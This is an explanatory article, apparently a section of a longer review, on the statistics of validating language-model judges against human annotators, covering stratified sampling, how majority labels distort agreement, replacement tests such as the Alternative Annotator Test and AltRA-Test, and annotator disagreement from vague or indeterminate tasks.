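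Small strata can also make intervals miss the true average too often, even without a pilot. With 100 labels divided in advance by the checker's confidence, the intervals for Post + reranking contained the true average in only 85.5 percent of runs.

### Lower error and worse rankings

More accurate averages don't always help identify the best system, which is what many groups want to know. With 250 labels per system, dividing the labels according to the checker's confidence lowered the error for most of the 19 systems, but it picked the true best system in only 97.2 percent of runs, compared with 99.1 percent for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system in 14.2 percent of runs, compared with 10.1 percent for proportional sampling.

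The confidence-based plan worked badly for the best system, whose answers people had found supported 71.4 percent of the time, against 65.5 percent for the runner-up. The plan raised the mean squared error of the estimate for that system by 51 percent, which gains on systems in the middle of the ranking can't offset.

Rankings also depend on whether errors in the systems' estimated scores cancel. If the labelled questions happen to be hard, every system tested on them looks worse, but the differences between systems stay fairly accurate. The confidence-based plan weakened this cancellation, probably because the systems had fewer labelled questions in common. Liu and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the increase in the average error of pairwise differences to the weaker cancellation. For picking the winner, however, the larger error in the best system's own estimate mattered more.

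### How the two studies fit together

Merlo and colleagues tested how well a sample measures the judge, which in the chatbot example means how often the judge agrees with the students. Liu and colleagues tested how well a sample measures the system that the judge scores, which in the same example means how many of the chatbot's answers the students would accept.

Stratifying by the judge's score helps estimate the average human rating if the score predicts that rating, which is what a judge is built to do. To help measure the judge's agreement with humans, the score has to predict the judge's own mistakes. Stratification can still greatly reduce the number of human ratings needed when a judge errs mainly on certain labels, as the results for mean absolute error show. But the gains that Liu and colleagues found for average ratings are not evidence that stratification will make kappa more precise,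 and the direct evidence on kappa is mixed.

Both studies support forming a few strata from the judge's output and labelling the same fraction of each. Merlo and colleagues got most of their savings on mean absolute error from the judge's grade alone, and Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within five to ten score bands, or fewer for small samples. More elaborate plans did better in some tests, but identifying those tests required all the human labels.

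### From thousands of items to sixty

Most of these experiments used hundreds of labels from pools of hundreds or thousands of items, whereas many validation studies have about 60 labels. If margins shrink with the square root of the number of labels, the results of Merlo and colleagues imply that 60 labels would give a margin of about 0.21 on the mean absolute error for Mistral on Deep Learning 2019 with random sampling, and 0.18 with stratification. For Llama's kappa on the same collection, the margins would be about 0.13 and 0.12. Even the 20 percent reduction in labels needed makes little difference at this size.

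Average ratings gain more. In smaller tests with 50 labels per system, using ten score bands still reduced the mean squared error on AttributedQA by 32 to 66 percent compared with ignoring the scores. In the same tests, corrections that needed a separate estimate for each band raised the error by 14 to 20 percent on AttributedQA and by 30 to 106 percent in the preference tests.

Using too many bands can also increase the error. HelpSteer3 has four types of task, so ten bands per type make 40 strata. With a total of 100 labels, 30 of these strata received only two labels each. Five bands per type gave a slightly smaller error with the Qwen judge.

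Unell and colleagues tested *Metric Match* on samples closer in size to a typical validation sample. They drew 5 to 50 items at a time from sets of 300 that people had rated, with 40 trials for each setting, and their method estimated agreement more accurately than stratified sampling did. But their stratified sampling took equal numbers of items from across the judge's score range and used no sampling weights, so this result is weak evidence against stratification with proper weights.

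A group with only 60 labels can't run such an experiment on its own data, because it doesn't have labels for the full set. It could use an older data set with many human labels if the judge, the instructions and the number of labels per draw are similar. Liu and colleagues advise choosing a plan on one set of data and testing it on another, because the plan that happens to do best in a comparison usually looks better than it is.

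### The stored labels as truth

In all of these experiments, the answer from the full pool is only as accurate as the stored human labels. If annotators misread the instructions in the same way throughout a pool, even a good sampling plan will reproduce their mistake. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about whether other annotators would have chosen the same labels.

That uncertainty applies to Deep Learning 2019, one of the collections used here. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), new annotators regraded material from it using the original grade descriptions. Wherever they chose a different grade, the judge's "true" error would change too, no matter how many of the original labels a plan had revealed.

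The problem largely disappears when there is an answer key. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested their estimates on benchmarks such as MATH-500, where the label records whether a model solved a mathematics problem. Such results show whether a statistical method works, but not how well it works when reasonable people disagree about the ratings.

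The stored labels also combine different numbers of opinions. A label in Chatbot Arena is one user's vote, one in AlpacaFarm is usually the average of four votes, and one in AttributedQA is the majority view of five raters. 250 revealed labels in AttributedQA can therefore represent 1,250 individual ratings. A single vote is noisier than a merged label, and no judge can predict that noise. This may be why score bands reduced the error by only 7 to 14 percent in Chatbot Arena.

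HelpSteer3 removed items with high disagreement before publishing its data, so redrawing samples from that data can't show how a plan would perform on the items that divided people most.

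## How a merged reference flatters or penalises the judge, and tests that allow for it

Many validation studies, including the scientific-laws benchmark, compare the judge's agreement with the merged human labels to the annotators' agreement with one another. This comparison is unfair because the merged labels usually contain fewer random mistakes than any one annotator's.

### How averaging raises the judge's score

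Suppose three students score every chatbot answer from 0 to 100. Any two students' scores correlate at 0.40, and the judge's scores also correlate at 0.40 with each student's, so the judge is exactly as close to a student as another student is. To find the judge's correlation with the students' average, first rescale everyone's scores to a variance of 1, which makes every covariance 0.40 as well. Then:

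- The covariance between the judge and the average is the average of three covariances, which is 0.40.
- The variance of the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.40) / 9 = 0.60, because each student's score varies by itself and together with two others.
- The correlation is 0.40 / √0.60 = 0.52.

The judge seems to have gained 0.12 on the students without changing at all. For k annotators whose scores correlate at r with one another, the general rule is

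correlation with the mean = correlation with one annotator × sqrt(k / (1 + (k − 1) r))

With five students, the judge's correlation would be 0.55, and with a very large panel 0.63. Averaging three annotators multiplies the judge's correlation by only 1.07 if they correlate at 0.80 with one another, but by 1.52 if they correlate at 0.15. Averaging therefore raises the judge's correlation more on tasks where people agree less.

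Majority votes have the same effect on yes-or-no labels. Suppose each student and the judge are right on 80 percent of answers and err independently. The judge and a single student are both right or both wrong on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent of answers. The majority is right on 89.6 percent, so the judge matches it on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74 percent. With equally common labels, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.48, which moves it from "fair" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

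### An audit with noisy annotators

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) encountered this effect in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a study of whether chatbots treat users differently depending on their names. Two language models rated the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5, one for how technical the language was and the other for helpfulness. To check these judges, the team had three of five annotators rate each of 198 answers and used the average of the three ratings as the human reference.

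The first two rows below give the published Pearson correlations. The other two follow from the rule above and the Spearman-Brown formula, assuming annotators' errors are independent.

| Correlation | Technicality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Between two annotators | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Between judge and mean of three | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Expected with the mean if the judge were like one more annotator | 0.46 | 0.23 |
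| Highest possible with the mean | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Both judges agreed with the averaged ratings far better than the annotators agreed with one another. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that averaging is the likely reason, but by this calculation it explains only about half of the gap for technicality and a quarter for helpfulness. The judges may have tracked the annotators' common view better than a typical annotator did. The team also reported, for each quality, whichever model correlated best with the human ratings, a selection that favours lucky results. With 198 answers, each judge's correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1.

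The last row shows that noise can also make a judge look worse. A judge that reproduced exactly what the annotators had in common would correlate at only 0.59 with their average helpfulness rating, because an average of three ratings is still noisy. Each judge reached about 73 percent of its maximum possible correlation, so the lower correlation for helpfulness probably reflects noisier human ratings rather than a weaker judge.

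### When an annotator's own vote counts

Some studies compare how often the judge matches the majority with how often each annotator does. This penalises the judge, because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority. In the example with 80 percent accuracy, a student differs from the majority only when both other students disagree with that student, which happens on 16 percent of answers. The student therefore matches the majority on 84 percent of answers, while the judge matches it on 74 percent, although they are equally accurate. In the first example, a student's scores have a correlation of 0.77 with the average, compared with 0.52 for the judge's.

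Both distortions appear in one set of results in *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The results use MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which five people each decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge was the model Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Comparison | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha: people with one another, judge with majority | 0.70 | 0.72 |
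| Labels that match the majority, own vote included | 88% | 82% |
| Labels that match one randomly chosen annotator | about 80% | about 74–77% |

The judge looks slightly better than a person in the first row and clearly worse in the second. The third row is an estimate from the published shares of unanimous, four-to-one and closer votes. It compares the judge and a person on the same basis, and the judge was somewhat worse.

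### Splitting items by how far people agreed

Elangovan and colleagues wanted to know whether the near-tie in alpha meant that the judge had learned to approximate the human majority. They divided the items by how the five people had voted:

| Human vote | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four to one | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
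| Closer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues found that the judge did better than people on contested items but worse on clear ones. They concluded that its apparent equality with people was largely an artefact of noisy labels. The same pattern appeared in ratings of summaries and preferences between chatbot replies.

In a simulation of the extreme case, two people labelled a set of items and a third labeller chose at random. When the two people disagreed on many items, the random labels seemed to match theirs better than theirs matched each other. This happens because when two people give an item different yes-or-no labels, any third label must match one of them.

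The warning is sound, but separating unanimous items from split ones exaggerates the difference in both directions. Alpha among people is 1.00 on unanimous items by definition, so any new rater, including another person, will fall short of it. A fourth student who is right 80 percent of the time, like the other three, would match them on 79 percent of the answers where they are unanimous. Where they split, the fourth would match the majority 68 percent of the time, although only one in three pairs among the original students agrees. A judge exactly as good as a person would therefore show the same pattern as Claude 3 Sonnet.

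A fairer check sets one person's label aside and compares both that person and the judge with the other four, on the items where those four agree. The published shares imply that the fifth person disagrees with the four on about 8 percent of these items, and the judge on about 12 percent. The judge did worse than people on clear items, but by much less than the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 suggests.

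### Scoring against one annotator at a time

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend that researchers usually avoid using the majority label. They instead score the judge against each annotator separately and average the scores. This can change which of two judges looks better, because scoring against the majority label gives a mistake on an obvious item the same weight as a mistake on a borderline one.

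Suppose the three students are unanimous on 60 of 100 answers and split two to one on the other 40. Judge A gets 10 of the unanimous answers wrong and always follows the majority on the split ones. Judge B gets every unanimous answer right but sides with the minority on 15 of the split ones. A agrees with the majority label on 90 percent of answers and B on 85 percent. Their average agreement with a single student is 77 percent for A and 82 percent for B. Pairs of students agree on 73 percent of answers on average.

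Which ranking is right depends on what the labels are for. B is the better judge if the students' differences are legitimate, or if a mistake that everyone would notice is worse than a debatable one. If instead every answer is truly right or wrong and all mistakes are equally harmful, Resnick and colleagues advise using the true answers where they are available, such as biopsy results for a tumour. They proved that no fixed number of annotators always gives the score that the true answers would give, and that a three-person majority can reverse a ranking that a single annotator would have got right. They consider tasks of this kind uncommon, but many checks of factual answers seem to fit the description.

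### How many annotators a judge is worth

A score of 77 percent against individual annotators is hard to interpret alone, since nobody can match people who contradict one another. Resnick and colleagues therefore compare the judge with panels of different sizes. They call the result rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined label scores as well as the judge. The procedure is:

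1. Set aside one annotator's label for each item, to score against.
2. Combine the labels of one, two, three or more other annotators, and score each combination against the label set aside.
3. Repeat with different annotators, and plot the average score against the size of the panel.
4. Find the point on this curve where the panel's score equals the judge's.

In the example with 80 percent accuracy and independent errors, the curve for majority votes looks like this:

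| Panel | Panel's accuracy | Match with another student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 student | 80% | 68% |
| 3 students | 89.6% | 74% |
| 5 students | 94.2% | 77% |
| Very large | 100% | 80% |

A judge that is right on 80 percent of answers matches another student 68 percent of the time, so it is equivalent to one student. A judge that is right on 90 percent matches 74 percent of the time and is equivalent to about three. The value need not be a whole number. In one illustration, Resnick and colleagues give a classifier 1.96 because it scores just below a panel of two.

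This measure suits the chatbot group better than a raw percentage because the group wants to know whether the judge can stand in for its panel. But the curve is so flat that small samples give imprecise estimates. If the group checks the better judge on 100 answers with three students, its 74 percent has a margin of about 6 points, so the judge could be equivalent to anywhere from one student to a nearly unlimited number. The group also needs more labels per answer than there are students in the largest panel it simulates, so with three students it can simulate panels of only one or two.

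A poor way of combining labels makes the judge look stronger relative to human panels. For example, a majority vote between two people, with ties settled by a coin toss, is no more accurate than one person. Resnick and colleagues instead use the labels already collected to estimate the probability of each possible next label. They proved this is the best method when the score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

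### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison between a judge and a person into a pass-or-fail test. It needs at least three annotators who label the same items, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Hold out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label agrees with the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the held-out annotator's label. For plain labels, this is the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same one.
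3. Count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the held-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is larger than the annotator's share minus a chosen margin.
5. Repeat with each annotator held out, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

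Suppose the group holds out student A and checks 100 answers. On 12 of them, the judge agrees with B and C but A does not. On 15, A agrees with B and C but the judge does not. The other 73 are ties, so the judge does at least as well as A on 85 answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 88. The judge is 3 percentage points behind, with a standard error of about 5 points.

Whether the judge wins depends on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 20 for experts. With a margin of 15, the judge's deficit is 12 points smaller than the margin, or 2.3 standard errors, and the judge wins this comparison before any correction for multiple tests. With a margin of 10, the difference is 7 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which is too small for the judge to win.

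They justify the wider margin for experts by the higher cost of experts' time. The wider margin also gives a judge the most leeway on tasks that need expert knowledge, where mistakes may matter most. In their experiments, nearly every judge failed on nearly every data set when the margin was below 5 points and passed on nearly every one when it was above 30, so a published pass means little without its margin. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and at least one passed on nine of the ten data sets.

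Holding out an annotator removes both distortions described above, because the judge and that annotator are both compared with the remaining annotators' labels, which neither helped produce. The test still rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal judge by their measure would always give the majority label, or the average for numerical scores.

Their test, like raw agreement, can also reward a judge for giving the most common score. In one data set, people rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources and gave the top score 89 percent of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed the test on these ratings and beat much stronger models, mainly because it also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

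### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test can't be used when each annotator labels only a few items, as crowd workers often do. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026 by a team that includes all three of its authors, needs at least three labels per item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item, draw three human labels and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the whole set.
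3. Replace one of the three labels for each item with the judge's, and calculate alpha again.
4. Subtract the first alpha from the second, and add a margin equal to 10 percent of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the first alpha.
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repeats.

If the students' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04. The judge passes if the sample shows clearly enough that alpha with the judge's labels is above 0.56.

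The 10 percent limit on growth in the panel's disagreement lets the judge disagree with individual annotators up to 15 percent more than they disagree with one another, provided the judge uses each label as often as people do. This is because three labels form three pairs, and replacing one label changes only two of them. With a human alpha of 0.60, the judge's alpha with a single annotator could be as low as 0.54.

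In simulations where the correct labels were known, when a judge was more accurate than the annotators, the test accepted it 88 percent of the time with 100 items, 94 percent with 150 and 98 percent with 200. When a judge was less accurate, the test accepted it less than 5 percent of the time. These simulations used four possible labels and six annotators per item. With yes-or-no labels, the test accepted better judges only 82 percent of the time with 200 items, and less often with 100. The chatbot group would therefore need more than 100 answers to have a good chance of recognising a better judge.

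The team then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video, making 201 pairs of judge and data set. With the default prompt, which calls for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 pairs, or 35 percent. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, it passed in 95, or 47 percent. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. With a majority vote over three prompts, a single method chosen in advance, the judge passed in 83 pairs.

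Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 judges passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed for ratings of how persuasive an argument was. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, alpha was higher with the judge's labels than without them, so the judge agreed with the annotators better than they agreed with each other.

One data set consists of small photographs whose contents are known, so the verdicts could be checked against an answer key. People label 94 percent of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

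### Why the annotators have to agree first

*AltRA-Test* confirms the central point that Elangovan and colleagues made about noisy labels. In its simulations, a judge that labelled at random never passed the test when the annotators' alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when alpha was below 0.05. Annotators who barely agree are close to random, so a random judge resembles them. The paper therefore advises researchers to use the test only when the annotators' alpha is at least 0.2. The helpfulness ratings in the name audit, with a correlation of 0.15 between annotators, would probably not qualify.

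With three annotators and 100 items, an alpha of 0.2 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the true value could be below 0.1. A group whose annotators only just reach the threshold should label more items before relying on that result.

In 2024, Elangovan and colleagues found that judges fell well behind people once human labels were consistent. Newer results are mixed. On the photographs, where human alpha was 0.88, replacing one label with Gemini 3.7 Flash's raised it to 0.90. But on ratings of how lonely a writer seemed, where human alpha was 0.90, the best judge with the default prompt lowered it to 0.61.

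The two replacement tests treat human disagreement in opposite ways. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller margin when annotators agree poorly, to stop weak judges from passing. *AltRA-Test* allows a larger one, so that judges on subjective tasks don't fail because of normal differences in opinion, and relies on the minimum of 0.2 to exclude random judges. The margins are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A wide margin is safer when low agreement comes from differences in opinion than when it comes from carelessness, but alpha doesn't distinguish between the two.

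### What a pass leaves open

A judge that passes either test can replace one annotator, but most groups want to replace the whole panel. In the running example, a judge that is right on 80 percent of answers is as accurate as any one student, so it should pass. If the group then replaces a majority vote of three students with this judge, label accuracy falls from 89.6 to 80 percent. Rater equivalence is more relevant to this decision, but it needs far more data.

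A pass also depends on who the annotators were. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could recruit weak annotators to make a judge look good. They ask researchers to publish the annotators' qualifications and their agreement with one another. Even if the annotators are capable, they may fall into two groups that see the task differently, and a judge can pass by following only the larger group.

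Passing the test also doesn't show that the judge's totals are right. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, and the students reject good answers as often as they accept bad ones. A lenient judge accepts every good answer and 40 percent of the bad ones. It is right on 80 percent of answers and matches each student 68 percent of the time, the same rate at which the students match one another. Replacing one student's labels with the judge's lowers alpha only from 0.36 to 0.35, far less than the margin of 0.06, so the judge would pass with enough items. Yet it would rate 70 percent of the answers acceptable, when only 50 percent are.

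A good judge can fail the test too. In a simulation with 100 items, the test rejected 12 percent of the judges that were better than the annotators. A judge can also fail because it avoids a mistake that the annotators share.

Mistakes shared by the judge and the annotators are the hardest problem, because they look like agreement. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the human labels are right on 90 percent of items. A perfect judge would match the labels on 90 percent of items, and so would a judge that repeated all of the human mistakes and added as many of its own. The labels can't be used to tell these judges apart, although the second would be right on only 80 percent of items.

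*AltRA-Test* includes a simulation of shared bias, in which people and the judge tended to choose the same wrong label when they erred. The test still accepted only 2 percent of the worse judges. In the simulation, however, each annotator and the judge made mistakes on the same items only by chance, whereas real people and language models may both overlook the same subtle error in a fluent answer. The paper states that its test can't detect errors that the judge shares with people.

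Detecting mistakes that the annotators and the judge share requires information from outside the panel. The chatbot group could look up the correct answers to a few dozen questions in the university's regulations. It should include questions where all three students and the judge accepted the chatbot's answer, because a shared mistake leaves no disagreement to investigate.

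## What merging hides when annotators disagree for a reason

Merging annotators' ratings usually hides their disagreement. A two-to-one vote gives the same label as a unanimous one, and scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean and median as three scores of 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches the human reference for both sets of scores, even though it is two points away from two of the three annotators in the first set.

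When three students rate a chatbot answer and one disagrees, taking the majority vote loses little if that student clicked the wrong button. But suppose the student rejected the answer because it left out the late enrolment fee, while the other two thought a short answer didn't need to mention fees. The majority vote then decides what counts as an acceptable answer, though nobody has discussed it.

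### Telling the causes apart

Some disagreements are slips, such as misreading a date. Others come from gaps in the instructions, which may not specify whether a correct but incomplete answer should pass. Sometimes the item lacks information. If a user asks "Can I still drop the course?" without saying which course, one student may imagine a course with an early deadline and another a course with a late one. Students can also understand the item and instructions the same way but hold answers to different standards.

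*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two of these problems. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". More context can resolve the ambiguity in the question about dropping a course, but it won't settle what "acceptable" means.

Asking the same students to rate some answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their old labels, helps measure slips. Suppose each student repeats their earlier label on 95 percent of answers, but two students agree on only 75 percent. If slips caused all the disagreement, two students would differ about as often as one student differs from their earlier self, on 5 percent of answers. They differ on 25 percent, so most of the disagreement is stable. Allowing for slips that hide or create a difference, the students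 hold different settled views on about 22 percent of answers. If each student had repeated only 75 percent of their own labels, slips could explain all of the disagreement.

People may remember their first labels, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Repeat ratings also can't separate a difference in standards from a misread instruction, because a student who misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it the same way twice. Written reasons are better for that:

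| Cause of a split | Second rating by the same person | Written reason | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often changes | Doesn't fit the label or the text | Correct the label |
| Unclear instructions | Usually stays the same | Cites a different reading of a rule | Rewrite the rule and rate again |
| Missing context | May change | Makes an assumption about the user | Add context or accept several labels |
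| Different standards | Usually stays the same | Accepts the same facts but weighs them differently | Choose a standard or report both |

Reasons take time to write, and people can invent them after rating, so a group might ask for them only on answers where the panel disagrees. Automatic judges need repeat ratings too. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how much language models' scores for the same material vary between runs. If the judge's label changes from run to run, a mismatch with the students may be a random error in the judge's label.

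### Choosing one label when two seem reasonable

Annotators often have to pick a single label even when they could defend more than one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model of this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The paper is the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, with new experiments.

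In the model, each annotator first forms a response set of every label they find reasonable for the item. Under forced choice, the annotator then picks one label from that set. With two labels, there are three possible sets: only "acceptable", only "not acceptable", or both.

Suppose 100 students read a chatbot answer that is correct but omits a deadline. 40 find only "acceptable" reasonable, 20 find only "not acceptable" reasonable, and 40 could defend either. The vote depends on what the last 40 do when they have to choose:

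| Choice of the 40 students who could defend either label | Votes for "acceptable" | Votes for "not acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 80 | 20 |
| Coin toss | 60 | 40 |
| Always "not acceptable" | 40 | 60 |

The students' views are the same in every row, but the majority label changes in the last one.

The reverse problem is worse: different views can produce the same votes, and researchers normally see only the votes. A 60 to 40 vote to accept the answer could come from 100 students with firm views. It could also come from 20 students who would only accept the answer and 80 who could defend either label and chose at random. The share of students who think it reasonable to reject the answer is 40 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

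Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even if annotators make no mistakes and researchers know how undecided annotators choose. With two labels, the votes give only one number, the share of acceptances. There are three possible response sets whose shares add up to 1, so two numbers are needed to describe them. Those shares can be worked out from the votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no annotator ever finds more than one label reasonable.

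They compare four ways to summarise the ratings of an item. Here is what each gives for the 100 students if those who could defend either label always vote "acceptable":

| Summary | Result for this answer |
|---|---|
| Most common vote | "Acceptable" |
| Vote shares | 80% "acceptable", 20% "not acceptable" |
| Labels that at least half of the students find reasonable | Both |
| Share of students who find each label reasonable | 80% for "acceptable", 60% for "not acceptable" |

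The last two summaries need response sets, so the group has to ask for all reasonable labels. The shares in the bottom row add up to more than 100 percent because 40 students count towards both labels. The third summary also depends on its cutoff. With a cutoff of 70 percent instead of half, only "acceptable" would remain.

### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

A judge that is a language model also has to choose when it rates two labels as reasonable, and it may lean the other way from people. It can then disagree with the human votes while finding the same labels reasonable as often as people do. One of the examples that Guerdan and colleagues constructed has two judges, Z and W, and two options:

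| | Forced choice: option 1 / option 2 | Finds option reasonable: option 1 / option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% / 60% | 50% / 60% |
| Judge Z | 40% / 60% | 40% / 100% |
| Judge W | 50% / 50% | 50% / 60% |

Judge Z reproduces the human votes exactly, so a comparison of vote shares puts it first. Judge W finds each option reasonable exactly as often as people do, so a comparison of response sets puts W first. (The printed example gives 60 instead of 100 percent for Z's second option, but the response sets it lists for Z imply 100. The correction makes the case against Z stronger.)

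The example shows that the rankings can reverse, but not how often they do. To study that, the team simulated 50 judges and 100 items. For each item, they drew a random mix of response sets for people and gave each judge a copy distorted to a varying degree. They also varied whether people and judges favoured the same label when they found several reasonable. They then used each measure of agreement to pick a judge and checked how well that judge did at the actual task, such as deciding which comments a website should block.

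When people and judges leaned the same way, the judges chosen using each measure were about equally good. When they leaned in opposite directions, using measures based on the most common vote, including Krippendorff's alpha, led to poor choices. In one such simulation, several judges tied for the best agreement with the human majority, although some were much worse at the task than others.

Clearer instructions helped a lot in these simulations. The team could pick as good a judge with one rating per item on a fully specified task as with three on an underspecified one. Annotators' random mistakes mattered less than their opposite leanings, but this result depends on how the team built the simulation, in which the judges' departures from human views were unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. The team's own analysis implies that a judge would gain an unfair advantage if annotators tended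 to make the same mistakes as that judge.

In simulations for the first version of the paper, decisions to allow or block an item based on one person's rating differed from decisions based on the whole simulated population for 30 percent of items. The simulated items were unusually contentious, because every mix of opinions was equally likely. With two labels and every split from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, a single rater would choose the minority label 25 percent of the time, and a majority of three raters would choose it 19 percent of the time. Most real pools contain many items that nearly everyone rates the same way, so the error rate should be lower.

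### Tests on real ratings

In the final version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including spotting toxic comments, checking summaries, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Judges selected by standard validation with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

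That figure is the largest gap, and it depends on an assumption about the annotators. The 11 data sets contain only forced choices, so the team had to reconstruct the human response sets by assuming how often someone who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have found the positive one reasonable. They repeated the analysis with different values for this rate.

The team collected more direct evidence about the judges by giving each model two prompts, one asking for the single best option and one asking for all options that could reasonably apply. Models sometimes rejected a label under the first prompt but included it under the second. How often they did this varied by model and by task, so no single correction would work for every judge.

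The first version of the paper has a detailed example with toxic comments, which shows how much the assumed value can matter. The released ratings combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. The team varied the share of people in that category who would also have found "toxic" reasonable. A comment counted as one to block if at least half of all people found "toxic" reasonable. The table shows how often the chosen judge made the same decision, when the team picked from five models with each of two measures:

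| Assumed share who also find "toxic" reasonable | Judge picked by match with majority vote | Judge picked by response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

If the share is 40 percent, choosing the judge that best matches the majority vote gives Claude Sonnet 3.5, which makes the right decision on 42 percent of comments, although Mistral Small would have been right on all of them. But at 20 percent or less, matching the majority vote gives the best of the five judges, while using the response-set measure gives a much worse one.

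Mistral Small's scores suggest why. It is right on 6 percent of comments at an assumed share of 0, and its score rises with the assumed share to 26, 52, 84 and finally 100 percent. A judge that blocked every comment would produce this pattern, because raising the assumed share makes more comments count as toxic. For the final version, the team selected toxicity comments with an agreement level between 20 and 50 percent. If this means that 20 to 50 percent of people had called each comment toxic, and the first version used similar comments, an assumed share of 40 percent would put every comment over the threshold. Even a comment that 20 percent had called toxic would reach 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 52 percent.

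The example is therefore weak evidence that using response sets leads to a better choice of judge, though it is good evidence that the choice can depend on something forced-choice ratings don't record.

### Three psychiatrists

The most detailed evidence of experts disagreeing for a reason comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, without knowing which model wrote each response. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two for potential harm and six for quality.

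Agreement was poor on every factor. The table shows five of the eight:

| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one rater | Intraclass correlation, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

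Averaging three ratings improves reliability, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts, but the formula treats all disagreement as error. On the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system, the differences were far too regular to be just error. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, and averaged 1.69 points more than C. When A gave a 4 and C a 2, their scores counted toward the mean as if both were 3, a score neither of them thought right.

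Jafari and colleagues' counts suggest that the negative alpha comes from a consistent gap between the psychiatrists' scores. This is simpler than their own explanation, that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, others scored it low. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4 and to 169 of the other 190, so C hardly distinguished between responses. A constant gap is enough to make alpha negative. If one person gave every response a 2 and another gave every response a 4, alpha would be about −1, although they never ranked two responses in opposite order.

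Subtracting each psychiatrist's average would remove the gap but wouldn't produce a useful reference. Nearly all of C's adjusted boundary scores would be the same, so the merged ranking would depend almost entirely on the other two psychiatrists' scores and would no longer reflect C's strict standard.

### Their reasons

Interviews with the psychiatrists explain the gap. Psychiatrist C gave a high score for boundaries only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for the response to suggest professional help without presenting itself as therapy. Because they applied different standards, asking either of them to be more careful wouldn't bring their scores closer.

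The interviews also revealed broader differences between the raters. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was lenient towards safe but limited responses. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so could judge a safe but cold response a failure. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model usually can't know.

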